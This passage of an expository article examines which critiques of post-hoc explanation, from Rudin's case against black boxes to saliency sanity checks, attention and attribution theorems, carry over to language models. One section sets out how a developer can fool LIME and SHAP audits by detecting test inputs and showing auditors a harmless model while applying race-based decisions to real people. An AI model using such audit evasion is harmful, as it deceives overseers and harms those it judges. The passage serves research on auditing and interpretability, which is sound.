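# Which parts of the critique of post-hoc explanation still apply to frontier language models

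## What is the critique of post-hoc explanation?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behavior, produced after training by a method that played no part in the training. A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, which a program sets during training to fit a collection of examples. During the 2010s, hospitals, lenders and courts adopted models whose workings outsiders could not follow, and researchers responded with many explanation methods. By the end of the decade, critics were arguing that these explanations were often wrong and could mislead the people who relied on them, and that serious decisions called for models simple enough to read. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that post-hoc analysis has long been the default way to study complex neural networks, so the dispute now extends to the language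 models behind chatbots.

The best-known statement of the critique is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. She calls a model a black box if its formula is too complicated for any person to understand or if its owner keeps the formula secret. A large neural network is usually a black box because it is too complicated, while a commercial credit score may be quite simple and still be one because its formula is secret.

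The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, often called a transparent model: its makers constrain its form during training so that people can follow specified parts of its computation. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give a very small one. Their program, CORELS, took records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and produced this list for predicting whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

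- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with one prior offence fails all three tests, so the prediction is no arrest; a second offence would reverse it. The list looks like a rule of thumb, but a program found it by searching for the list that minimises

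(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Anyone can also see oddities in the resulting list, such as that being male affects the prediction at 20 but not at 21. Rudin and two co-workers later wrote that they did not recommend using this list, but they valued it because people could criticise it.

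How easy a model is to understand depends as much on its size as on its form. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an unwieldy rule list or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Surrogate models and saliency maps are two kinds of post-hoc explanation that come up constantly in the older debate. A surrogate model is a simpler model that researchers fit to imitate the black box and then treat as an explanation of it. A saliency map gives each pixel of an image, or each word of a text, a score meant to show how much it influenced the output.

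Either can be convincing even when it is wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction about a defendant with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's real reasons.

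Showing that an explanation helps users does not show that it is faithful to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgements of quality, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

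Lipton had warned earlier that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands may end up, deliberately or not, with "misleading but plausible explanations". Lipton compares this to hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. In one of Lipton's examples, one model chooses actions in a game and another explains the strategy in words. Training rewards the second model for matching what human players said about their own play, regardless of whether its explanations match the first model's decisions.

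### Rudin's argument

Rudin's essay concerns high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical diagnosis. It first argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data, after ordinary preprocessing. Structured data here means tables whose columns are meaningful in themselves, such as age or number of past strokes. This challenges the usual defence of black boxes, which is that they predict better. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms Rudin's team compared differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models and finding and fixing faults in the data. There is also a theoretical reason to expect good simple models. When data are limited, many different models fit them almost equally well, and a large, varied set of good models (a "Rashomon set") probably includes some that people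 can read.

The Florida data support the claim. The rule lists from CORELS averaged 66.5% accuracy on held-out cases, against 66.0% for COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Later comparisons are mostly favourable, with exceptions. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven tabular datasets using macro F1, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1. On six of them, the best interpretable model came within about 0.02 of the best black box or slightly beat it. On the seventh, it scored 0.878 against the black box's 0.942. These results depend heavily on what counts as interpretable. The strongest "interpretable" entry was usually the paper's own specially built neural network, while plain logistic regression, a weighted sum of the inputs, fell as low as 0.224 on a dataset where the best black box reached 0.638. Jacovi and Goldberg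 caution that inherent interpretability is itself a claim that needs testing. The accuracy argument therefore holds up reasonably well for tables, provided someone does the work of finding the right model, which Rudin concedes can be considerable.

Another argument is that an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some input. If the explanation matched the black box on every input, it would compute the same function, and people could use it instead. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) turns this into a theorem by defining the complexity K of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it. Let f be the model and g an explanation with K(g) < K(f). If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g), a contradiction.

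How much this matters depends on where the explanation and the model disagree. Rudin argues that if explanations are right 90% of the time, a user who cannot tell which 10% are wrong has no good reason to trust any of them. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that explanations lose information but draw the milder conclusion that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness and work out when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Rao also proves that an explanation limited to one region of inputs can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate there, so modest explanations of particular cases remain possible.

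Even a surrogate that matches a model's outputs almost perfectly may compute them differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score marks a defendant as high-risk based only on whether he has more than three prior arrests. There are 1,000 defendants, half from group A and half from group B. Because of how police have patrolled the town, 450 people in group A have more than three prior arrests and only 50 in group B do. A surrogate that labels everyone in group A high-risk and everyone in group B low-risk then agrees with the score in 900 of the 1,000 cases: the 450 high-risk members of A and the 450 low-risk members of B. The surrogate is 90% accurate at predicting the score, but as an explanation it is wrong in every case, because the score doesn't use group membership.

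Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found a large coefficient for race after controlling for age, sex and criminal history, and concluded that the score was biased against black defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct the score. They reasoned that little besides age should affect the scores of people with no criminal record, so the lowest scores at each age should show the effect of age. That effect was not linear. The general score fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. A model that treats the effect of age as linear will misestimate it, and because race is correlated with age in these data, the race coefficient can absorb the error. After they subtracted the nonlinear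 age effect, adding race barely helped to predict the remainder, reducing the typical error of one method from 0.520 to 0.506.

None of this shows that COMPAS is unbiased. The reconstruction rests on assumptions that only the score's owner could check, and the COMPAS questionnaire includes items that may stand in for social class, such as how hard a person finds it to get a job above minimum wage. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) still describes the score's dependence on race as unclear. But a surrogate that uses race and predicts the score well does not establish that the score itself uses race.

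An explanation can also be accurate and say too little. Rudin's example is a photograph of a husky for which the saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both show where the network is looking, and neither shows what it does with what is there. A demonstration that prints only the map for the correct label hides the difficulty. (Other researchers were testing saliency maps by experiment at about the same time.)

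A black box also makes it harder for judges to combine a model's score with relevant facts that are not in the database, which they often know. COMPAS, for example, does not consider how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to account for that themselves. A points system lets a judge see how much age and criminal record contribute to the score and weigh the charge on the same scale. A black box gives the judge a number without showing what went into it, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know COMPAS leaves out the current charge.

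Complicated models also invite clerical mistakes. The COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 items. If a typist gets each one wrong 1% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that a form contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73,

so about 73% of forms would have a mistake somewhere. That figure describes the whole form, however, and the company that sells COMPAS objects to treating the whole form as the risk score. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the items assess a person's needs and the risk score has six inputs only. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, acknowledge that the score for violent reoffending draws on at most 26 of the 137 variables. At 26 items the same sum gives 23%. That is still a lot of forms for a decision about someone's liberty,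 though an error on a form need not change the score much.

When something goes wrong, investigators have to debug two models, the original and its explanation. Secrecy can make this impossible. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, who was refused parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score. He later found the mistake on his form but could not show that it had affected the score, because the formula was a trade secret.

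Companies profit from keeping their models secret, and Rudin regards this as the hardest obstacle to remove. A company can't charge much for a three-line rule list. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. The company that sells a score also doesn't bear the consequences when a wrong score lengthens someone's prison sentence. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least require sellers to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

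### What there is to explain in a language model

Some of these arguments assume that a readable model could do the task, while others apply to any explanation. This difference matters for language models, which are black boxes because of their complexity, and many of which are also secret.

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using arithmetic on that list and the lists of earlier tokens, with constants fixed in training. The list a layer produces for a token is that token's activation at that layer.

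From the last activation the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If only three tokens were possible, with scores of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating these steps can produce a whole essay or a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before an answer.

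Someone with a copy of the model can inspect every number in this process, but there are billions of them, and hardly any means something on its own the way "more than three prior offences" does. Researchers have therefore looked for larger units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each direction, together with the pattern of text that activates it, a feature, and they read it as a concept the model represents. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another and the output for one prompt, inside a replacement model that researchers build from more readable parts to stand in for the original. A self-explanation is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output.

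SAEs and replacement models are approximations, as the surrogates of COMPAS were. An SAE's reconstruction never matches the activation exactly, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* lists this error among the basic limits of post-hoc methods. A self-explanation involves no second model and is produced by the same next-token procedure as the answer. A model can learn from human writing what a good reason sounds like, so the reason it gives may have had nothing to do with its answer.

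## What did the tests of saliency maps and other early explanations show?

Rudin's husky example used a single photograph. In the same year, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) systematically tested whether saliency maps depend on the model they are supposed to explain.

They compared several ways of drawing a map. The simplest is the gradient, which gives each pixel x_j the rate at which the class score S changes when that pixel changes slightly, ∂S/∂x_j. Gradient-times-input multiplies this rate by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image b, often all black, to the real image x:

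IG_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα.

Guided backpropagation discards negative values while tracing the score back through the network, which produces sharper images. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer to mark a coarse region of the image, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that region by the guided-backpropagation map.

### The sanity checks

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, in 17 steps from output to input, and redrew the maps after each step. This erased everything the network had learned, so a map that explained what it had learned should have changed. In the other test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

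The gradient and GradCAM passed the test, but Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed as the weights became random. Adebayo and colleagues compared these two methods to an edge detector, an image-processing tool that outlines objects without using any model. An edge detector's output can also look like a sensible explanation, because people expect the evidence for "bird" to be at the bird's edges.

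Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. The bird was still visible in their maps after many layers had been randomized, but the signs, which separate pixels that count for the label from pixels that count against it, lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers changed. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply by the input. If the score is a weighted sum of pixels, S = Σ w_j x_j, the gradient is the weights w, so random weights give a map of noise. Gradient-times-input gives w_j x_j, which is zero wherever the picture is black, so the outline of the object survives even when the weights are random.

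Two groups later objected to the test itself. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had confounded the results. A picture of a handwritten digit on a black background contains nothing else to highlight, so a trained and an untrained network may produce similar maps even if the method works. They built tasks where they knew the right map. In one, they added a shape to some of the digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and neither map looked like the one from a random network. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on these tasks.

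Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the scoring favoured noise. The test rewards low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and two maps of unrelated random noise have almost none. A method that output only random noise would therefore score almost perfectly. They also showed that a faithful map should stay partly the same. If the lower layers, which have not been randomised, do not respond to a patch of lake in the image, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random. In tests that blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the sanity checks.

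Failing the check on one task does not show that a method ignores the model in general, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also concludes. Passing shows even less, and Yona and Greenfeld concede that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad. Still, none of the critics disputes that a convincing picture is not evidence until someone has checked what the same method draws for an untrained network. Researchers have since run the same control on sparse autoencoders.

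### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

Most saliency maps need access to a network's internals, whereas LIME and SHAP need only its outputs, which made them popular for auditing commercial models. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP uses a method from game theory to estimate how much each input contributes on average when added to different subsets of the other inputs. It replaces the inputs left out of each subset with values from background data.

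Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered copies are easy to recognise. Changing a defendant's record at random tends to produce combinations that no real defendant has. Someone who wants to hide a biased model f can therefore train a detector for such records and deploy

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where ψ is a harmless model. Real people get the biased decisions, while the auditor's explanation describes mostly ψ.

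They tried this with a classifier that labelled defendants in the COMPAS data high-risk based only on race. For ψ they used a made-up feature uncorrelated with race. LIME then ranked the made-up feature as most important for every held-out defendant. In one example, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the made-up feature received a coefficient of the same size. The attack worked less well on SHAP. With one made-up feature, it moved race out of first place for 84% of defendants; with two, it did so for 67%. The version built against SHAP also agreed with the original biased classifier on only 91% of COMPAS cases, and on 75% of cases in a dataset about crime in American communities.

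The attack requires a dishonest developer who knows roughly how the auditor will work, since a classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. It shows that both methods depend heavily on how a model behaves on inputs it will never receive in use, and an honest developer has no particular reason to care about that behavior. It is not evidence that ordinary models mislead these tools by accident.

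### The dispute over attention

Researchers who worked on text could instead use attention weights, without altering any inputs. Many language networks contain an attention mechanism, which gives the tokens of a text weights that add up to one and uses them to average the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. Because the model computes these weights anyway, researchers often printed them as heat maps and treated the brightest words as the reasons for the output.

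Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that interpretation on recurrent networks, which process text word by word and were standard before transformers. They ranked words by attention and compared this ranking with one based on gradients and one based on how much the prediction changed when they removed a word. For film reviews, the attention ranking scored about 0.37 against the gradient ranking and about 0.30 against the word-removal ranking, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When the task was sorting hockey posts from baseball posts, the scores were between 0.05 and 0.14.

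Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, the model put its attention on "waste", which looks like a good reason for its prediction. A different set of weights, which favoured "was", gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by 0.006. They argued that if both patterns give the same prediction, neither can be the reason for it. There were exceptions, such as when the model found that a patient had diabetes. That decision depended on a few words in the medical notes, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

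Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the network would never have produced the substitute weights. The part of the network that computes attention is trained together with the rest, so weights swapped in by hand, separately for each text, don't correspond to any model that someone could train. They added that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

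Their experiments were more informative than the argument about definitions. When they fixed attention to be equal for all words, the score on the hockey and baseball posts fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. The model hardly needed attention there, so that task could not settle the question. On the diabetes notes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. They then gave the attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the original model's weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while giving the same answers. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. On another medical task, however, the weights trained to differ did just as well as the originals, scoring 0.932 against 0.931.

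Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the finding that attention agrees poorly with gradients and deletion, so the exchange leaves little support for reading a heat map directly. Jain and Wallace suggested, plausibly, that the agreement is poor because each position's numbers already contain information from the surrounding words by the time the network assigns attention to it. In a simple network without this mixing, agreement between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers mix information across positions at every layer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) concluded that anyone who wants to know which tokens mattered should use methods designed to measure that.

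### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Methods designed for the purpose have limits of their own, and some of them are provable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that their inventors had advertised as virtues. Write Φ_j for the score a method gives to input j of model f, at example x, relative to a baseline distribution μ. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

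Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ.

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, f(x) = Σ_j f_j(x_j), the score for input j depends only on f_j and that input's baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output changes when x_j moves within a distance δ of its current value, for instance whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside that range, which it nearly always does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a simple piecewise-linear shape outside it, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

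Take any rule that looks only at the attribution and decides between two behaviours, say "rising" and "falling". Let Spec be its chance of being right on the least favourable rising model, and Sens its chance on the least favourable falling one. Then

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens.

A coin flip scores one half on each and already reaches this limit.

A model with one input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the example be x = 1, so completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). Suppose that between 0.9 and 1.1 one model follows f(z) = z − 1 and another follows f(z) = 1 − z, and that both return 0 at the baseline. Both get an attribution of 0, although the first is rising at x = 1 and the second is falling. If the first model returned −5 at the baseline instead, its attribution would be 5, even though its behavior near x = 1 would be unchanged.

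A model can therefore depend on an input that scores zero, and raising an input with a positive score may not raise the output. People do assume otherwise. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took near-zero Shapley values (the quantity SHAP estimates) to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

This is a worst-case result, and it might not hold for trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they varied an input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in nearly every case. The plain gradient and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method beat chance by much on images.

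The theorem does not rule out every method. The attributions are correct for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, since it measures only their effect. A user can also run the model on many nearby inputs and compare the outputs, which is slow but dependable. For a test of whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a reasonably smooth model, the paper estimates that about 20,000 runs give no false alarms and catch a real effect over 90% of the time.

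Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. If income and postcode carry much the same information, one good model may rely on income and an equally good one on postcode. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no full ranking of such inputs can be both faithful and stable.

### The missing baseline

Almost all of these methods compare an input with a version in which something is absent, but for most models nobody has defined absence. Covering part of a photograph with a black square adds a black square to the image. If the score for "dog" drops when the square covers the dog's ear, the ear may have mattered, or the network may have been extrapolating because its training images contained no such square. The choice of baseline, the input used to represent absence, also matters in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients generally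 did worse with a baseline of zeros than with one that set each input to its minimum, and a user can't know in advance which is right.

Text has the same problem in a different form. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces a word with a special mask token, so that the model reads "He is a … hand" instead of "He is a green hand", and maintains that this avoids unnatural inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. A diffusion language model learns by filling in masked tokens, so it has learned to treat the mask as an absence of information. Most chatbots run on models that learn to predict the next token, and those have no trained equivalent. To them a mask token, a blank or a row of zeros is simply strange text. The second view is more convincing, because a token doesn't come to mean "nothing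 here" just because a researcher uses it that way. (Some developers have tried to train models to cope with missing tokens.)

One workaround is to replace the word with a plausible alternative. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes one such method, ReAgent, in a comparison across six models. Substitution produces ordinary text, but replacing "green" with "skilled" measures the effect of having one word rather than the other, which may differ a good deal from the effect of having no word there.

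This is more serious when someone cuts half a word than when they cut a whole paragraph from a long document, because the document usually still reads normally without the paragraph.

### Token attribution on current language models

Users of language models often want to know whether the model would have written a particular sentence without a particular source. Anyone can find out by deleting the source and running the model again, a brute-force method that the impossibility theorem does not cover. But leaving out each token of a 100,000-token prompt in turn takes 100,000 runs, so researchers use scores that need less computation to predict what deletion would do. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists the same families of methods as before (deletion, gradients, local surrogates, Shapley values and attention) and notes that researchers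 have adapted them to models that write long answers.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use two measures of success. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the model's answer Y after removing the k highest-scoring pieces of the input X:

log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without the top k pieces).

The other measure is whether the summed scores correctly rank the results of removing random sets of pieces. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaging attention over the whole model is often quite inaccurate, in line with Jain and Wallace. But a transformer has many attention heads, and their weights differ. When a small model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football match, one head gave high weight to the three distances in the report and others to apparently unrelated words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave each head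 a coefficient, fitted so that the weighted sum predicts the effect of real deletions. With those coefficients, attention did about as well as methods that run many deletions for every new answer, using a fraction of the computation. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) also reports that removing the text picked out by its attention-based method strongly changed the probability of two open models' answers. So Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that attention carries information about what matters, but researchers needed experiments on the model to extract it.

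Gradient scores do worse when the evidence is spread across the text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a score for recovering the top-ranked tokens minus a score for disrupting them, so that a useless ranking gets about zero. Gradient-times-input got 29.15 on questions with an answer in a passage and 1.69 on film reviews, where the sentiment runs through the whole text. Every competing method scored much lower on the reviews, though the paper's own method kept much of its lead. *DMDIntel* (2026) found a related problem in hate speech. Integrated gradients picked out the openly abusive words, whose removal did change the output, but missed context that made the rest of a message hostile.

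A score can also get the order of contributions roughly right but their sizes wrong. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) studies an experimental design that builds its predictions from weighted "senses" of the words it has read, so each sense has an explicit contribution. In versions where contributions simply add up, the stated contribution matched the effect of removal exactly. In versions with an added non-linear layer, rankings by stated contribution and by effect of removal correlated at only 0.77 to 0.82, and the typical contribution was off by 43% to 48%. Removing the ten top contributions still cut the probability of the predicted word about fortyfold, while removing ten random ones did almost nothing. Such scores may be good enough for finding the passage an answer came from, but not for saying how much each passage counted.

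Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, explain where such errors come from and offer a partial remedy. They give each token a dial w_i that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (removed), and expand the model's output φ(w) around the full prompt:

φ(w) = φ(0) + first-order terms + second-order terms + …

Gradient methods keep only the first-order terms, so they leave out everything that depends on curvature or on interactions between tokens. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition called stability, one algorithm can estimate the effect of removing each token to within an error proportional to ε, with 99% probability. It needs on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε runs, regardless of the prompt's length. A proof also shows that no algorithm of this general kind can do substantially better.

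The older methods lacked this guarantee, but it depends on the stability condition, and the experiments by Liaw and colleagues used a model with only about a billion parameters. It also brings back the problem of the missing baseline, because setting a dial to 0.5 requires a half-deleted token. Liaw and colleagues say there is no agreed way to make one and that some ways will break the stability condition. They do it by reducing the attention that other tokens give to the token.

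The tests still have quirks, as the sanity checks did. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that some of them use a token's score as the probability of keeping it. A method that assigns larger scores then keeps more of the text, and can look more faithful for that reason alone. Most of this evidence also comes from small open models. Outsiders usually can't compute gradients or read attention weights for the strongest commercial systems, though they can delete text from a prompt and see how the output changes.

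Even exact deletion effects can be misleading. Suppose two documents in a prompt both contain the date of a treaty, and the model gives the right date with probability 0.95. Removing either document alone leaves the probability at 0.95, but removing both lowers it to 0.10. Deleting one document at a time therefore gives each a score of zero, though together they raise the probability by 0.85. The model may also have learned the date in training, in which case removing both documents changes nothing, whether or not the model used them. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts existing methods to this problem by labelling each passage as either a source that shaped the answer or one the model did not need. One of the methods counts a passage as a source if it receives at least 1/k of the total score, where k is the number of passages.

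## Which arguments depend on the kind of model being explained?

Rudin wrote about models that answer one question from a table of facts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. People use the same language model for tasks as different as summarising a contract and correcting a computer program. The table below lists what each argument assumes and how well it applies to language models.

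| Argument | What it assumes | For a general-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| A readable model would predict as well | Meaningful columns, one fixed question, enough past cases | Fails for open-ended work, returns for narrow decisions on tables |
| People can follow the whole model | A few rules or terms | Fails |
| Users cannot combine the output with outside facts | The model returns a bare score | Weaker: users can add facts in words but cannot set their weight |
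| Long forms invite clerical mistakes | A fixed questionnaire | Changes form: a harmless difference in layout can alter the answer |
| A simpler account must be wrong somewhere | The account stands in for the model on every input | Holds for complete accounts, not for answers to single questions |
| Equal outputs can hide different mechanisms | Nothing about the model | Holds |
| A true account can leave out what matters | Nothing about the model | Holds |
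| People accept plausible stories | People judge an explanation by how it sounds | Holds, and the model can now write the story |
| Investigators must debug two models | The explanation is itself a model | Holds for sparse autoencoders and replacement models |
| Secrecy prevents checking | The owner withholds the model | Stronger where the weights are closed |

### Could a readable model do the same work?

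The accuracy argument assumes data with columns such as "number of prior offences", which a rule can use directly. A language model's input is tokens, whose meaning depends on the words around them. The word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence but does very little in "not only", and a rule list would have to cover such combinations across every subject people write about. It would also have to produce a page of text instead of one of two answers. Rudin acknowledges that the choice of algorithm matters much more for raw inputs such as pixels and sound.

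Rudin also expected that, among many equally accurate models, some would be simple. Developers have trained many language models of similar ability, but the capable ones are all enormous. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, accepts that many modern models have no known interpretable-by-design form. Such forms may still exist, and a readable model need not be small. Rudin describes an image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, and developers have begun to build language models with readable parts, such as Steerling-8B. For now, people who need a capable general-purpose model can't use a rule list instead, but they can still decide that a particular task doesn't need such a model.

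### Language models on tables

Some organisations use language models for narrow decisions on structured data, and Rudin's original argument applies in full to those uses. *TabSHAP* (2026) describes a way to explain language models that classify table rows in healthcare and finance. The method removes a whole field at a time, such as "Age: 50", because deleting single tokens can garble the prompt. This is a sensible fix, and *TabSHAP* presents the method as enabling responsible use in high-stakes settings. But Rudin would still question the use of a language model for these decisions.

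The evidence mostly supports asking whether a simpler model would do as well. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) tested several models on ten classification datasets. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning switched off and no examples to learn from, reached a macro F1 of 0.625. Logistic regression trained on all the available rows reached 0.747, and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, reached 0.800.

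This comparison favours the trained models, because they had seen labelled rows. Zhang and colleagues also gave both kinds of model the same examples. With 16 rows, logistic regression scored 0.586, while Kev-27B, a language model adapted to return a probability for each permitted answer, scored 0.627. With 64 rows, they scored almost the same, at 0.692 and 0.693. So a language model has an advantage when there are hardly any past cases, as with a new disease, whereas a bank may have thousands of old loans to learn from.

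*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared LightGBM with three small language models, which were given no examples, on records of about 396,000 loans. LightGBM ranked a repaid loan above a defaulted one 73% of the time, compared with 61% to 67% for the language models and 50% for guessing. AlMarri and colleagues call LightGBM transparent, but they allowed theirs up to 10,000 decision trees, which is more than anyone could read. Their result therefore shows that the lender did not need a language model, but not that a readable model would have been enough. The logistic regression scores are better evidence for that.

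Readable models are sometimes less accurate than black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an additive model built from smooth curves scored 0.900 on the same ranking measure, while a black box scored 0.917. Rudin's proposed ban would allow that black box, because it applies only where a readable model performs equally well. Recent evidence from Rudin's field is more favourable to readable models. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a system that had been in use for over 15 years. Their interpretable models predicted better, had smaller differences in error rates between groups, and ensured that an inmate's progress in rehabilitation lowered the risk score.

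The number of columns may be part of the difficulty for language models. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables to classify in a single pass. It was the only one of the nine methods they compared that got worse as they added columns. With about 16 columns or more, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. Garnelo works for a company that builds prediction models for tables. The test also allowed no tools. A current model with tools could write a program that fits a logistic regression, but then the regression would make the decisions, and people could read it.

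Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, divide the work in this way. A language model proposes medical rules, ordinary software tests them on patient records that the language model never sees, and the hospital ends up with a short checklist. One checklist, for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, gives one point for each of these:

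- Lung function has fallen by at least 15% from its best level in five years.
- Lung function is at or below 50% of the predicted value.
- Lung function is at or below 30% of the predicted value.
- The patient has needed intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 at home.

Two points mean high risk, so a patient at 25% of predicted lung function is classed as high risk on that measurement alone. Across eight other tasks, the checklists averaged 0.71 on the ranking measure, against 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.73 for a decision tree. The average was 0.59 when a language model wrote the checklists without testing them on data. People can therefore use a language model to build a transparent alternative for narrow decisions.

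### Adding facts in words

Rudin objects that a judge using a COMPAS score has to weigh the current charge separately. This objection depends on the model returning only a number, so it does not apply as stated to a language model, where the judge could type the charge into the prompt.

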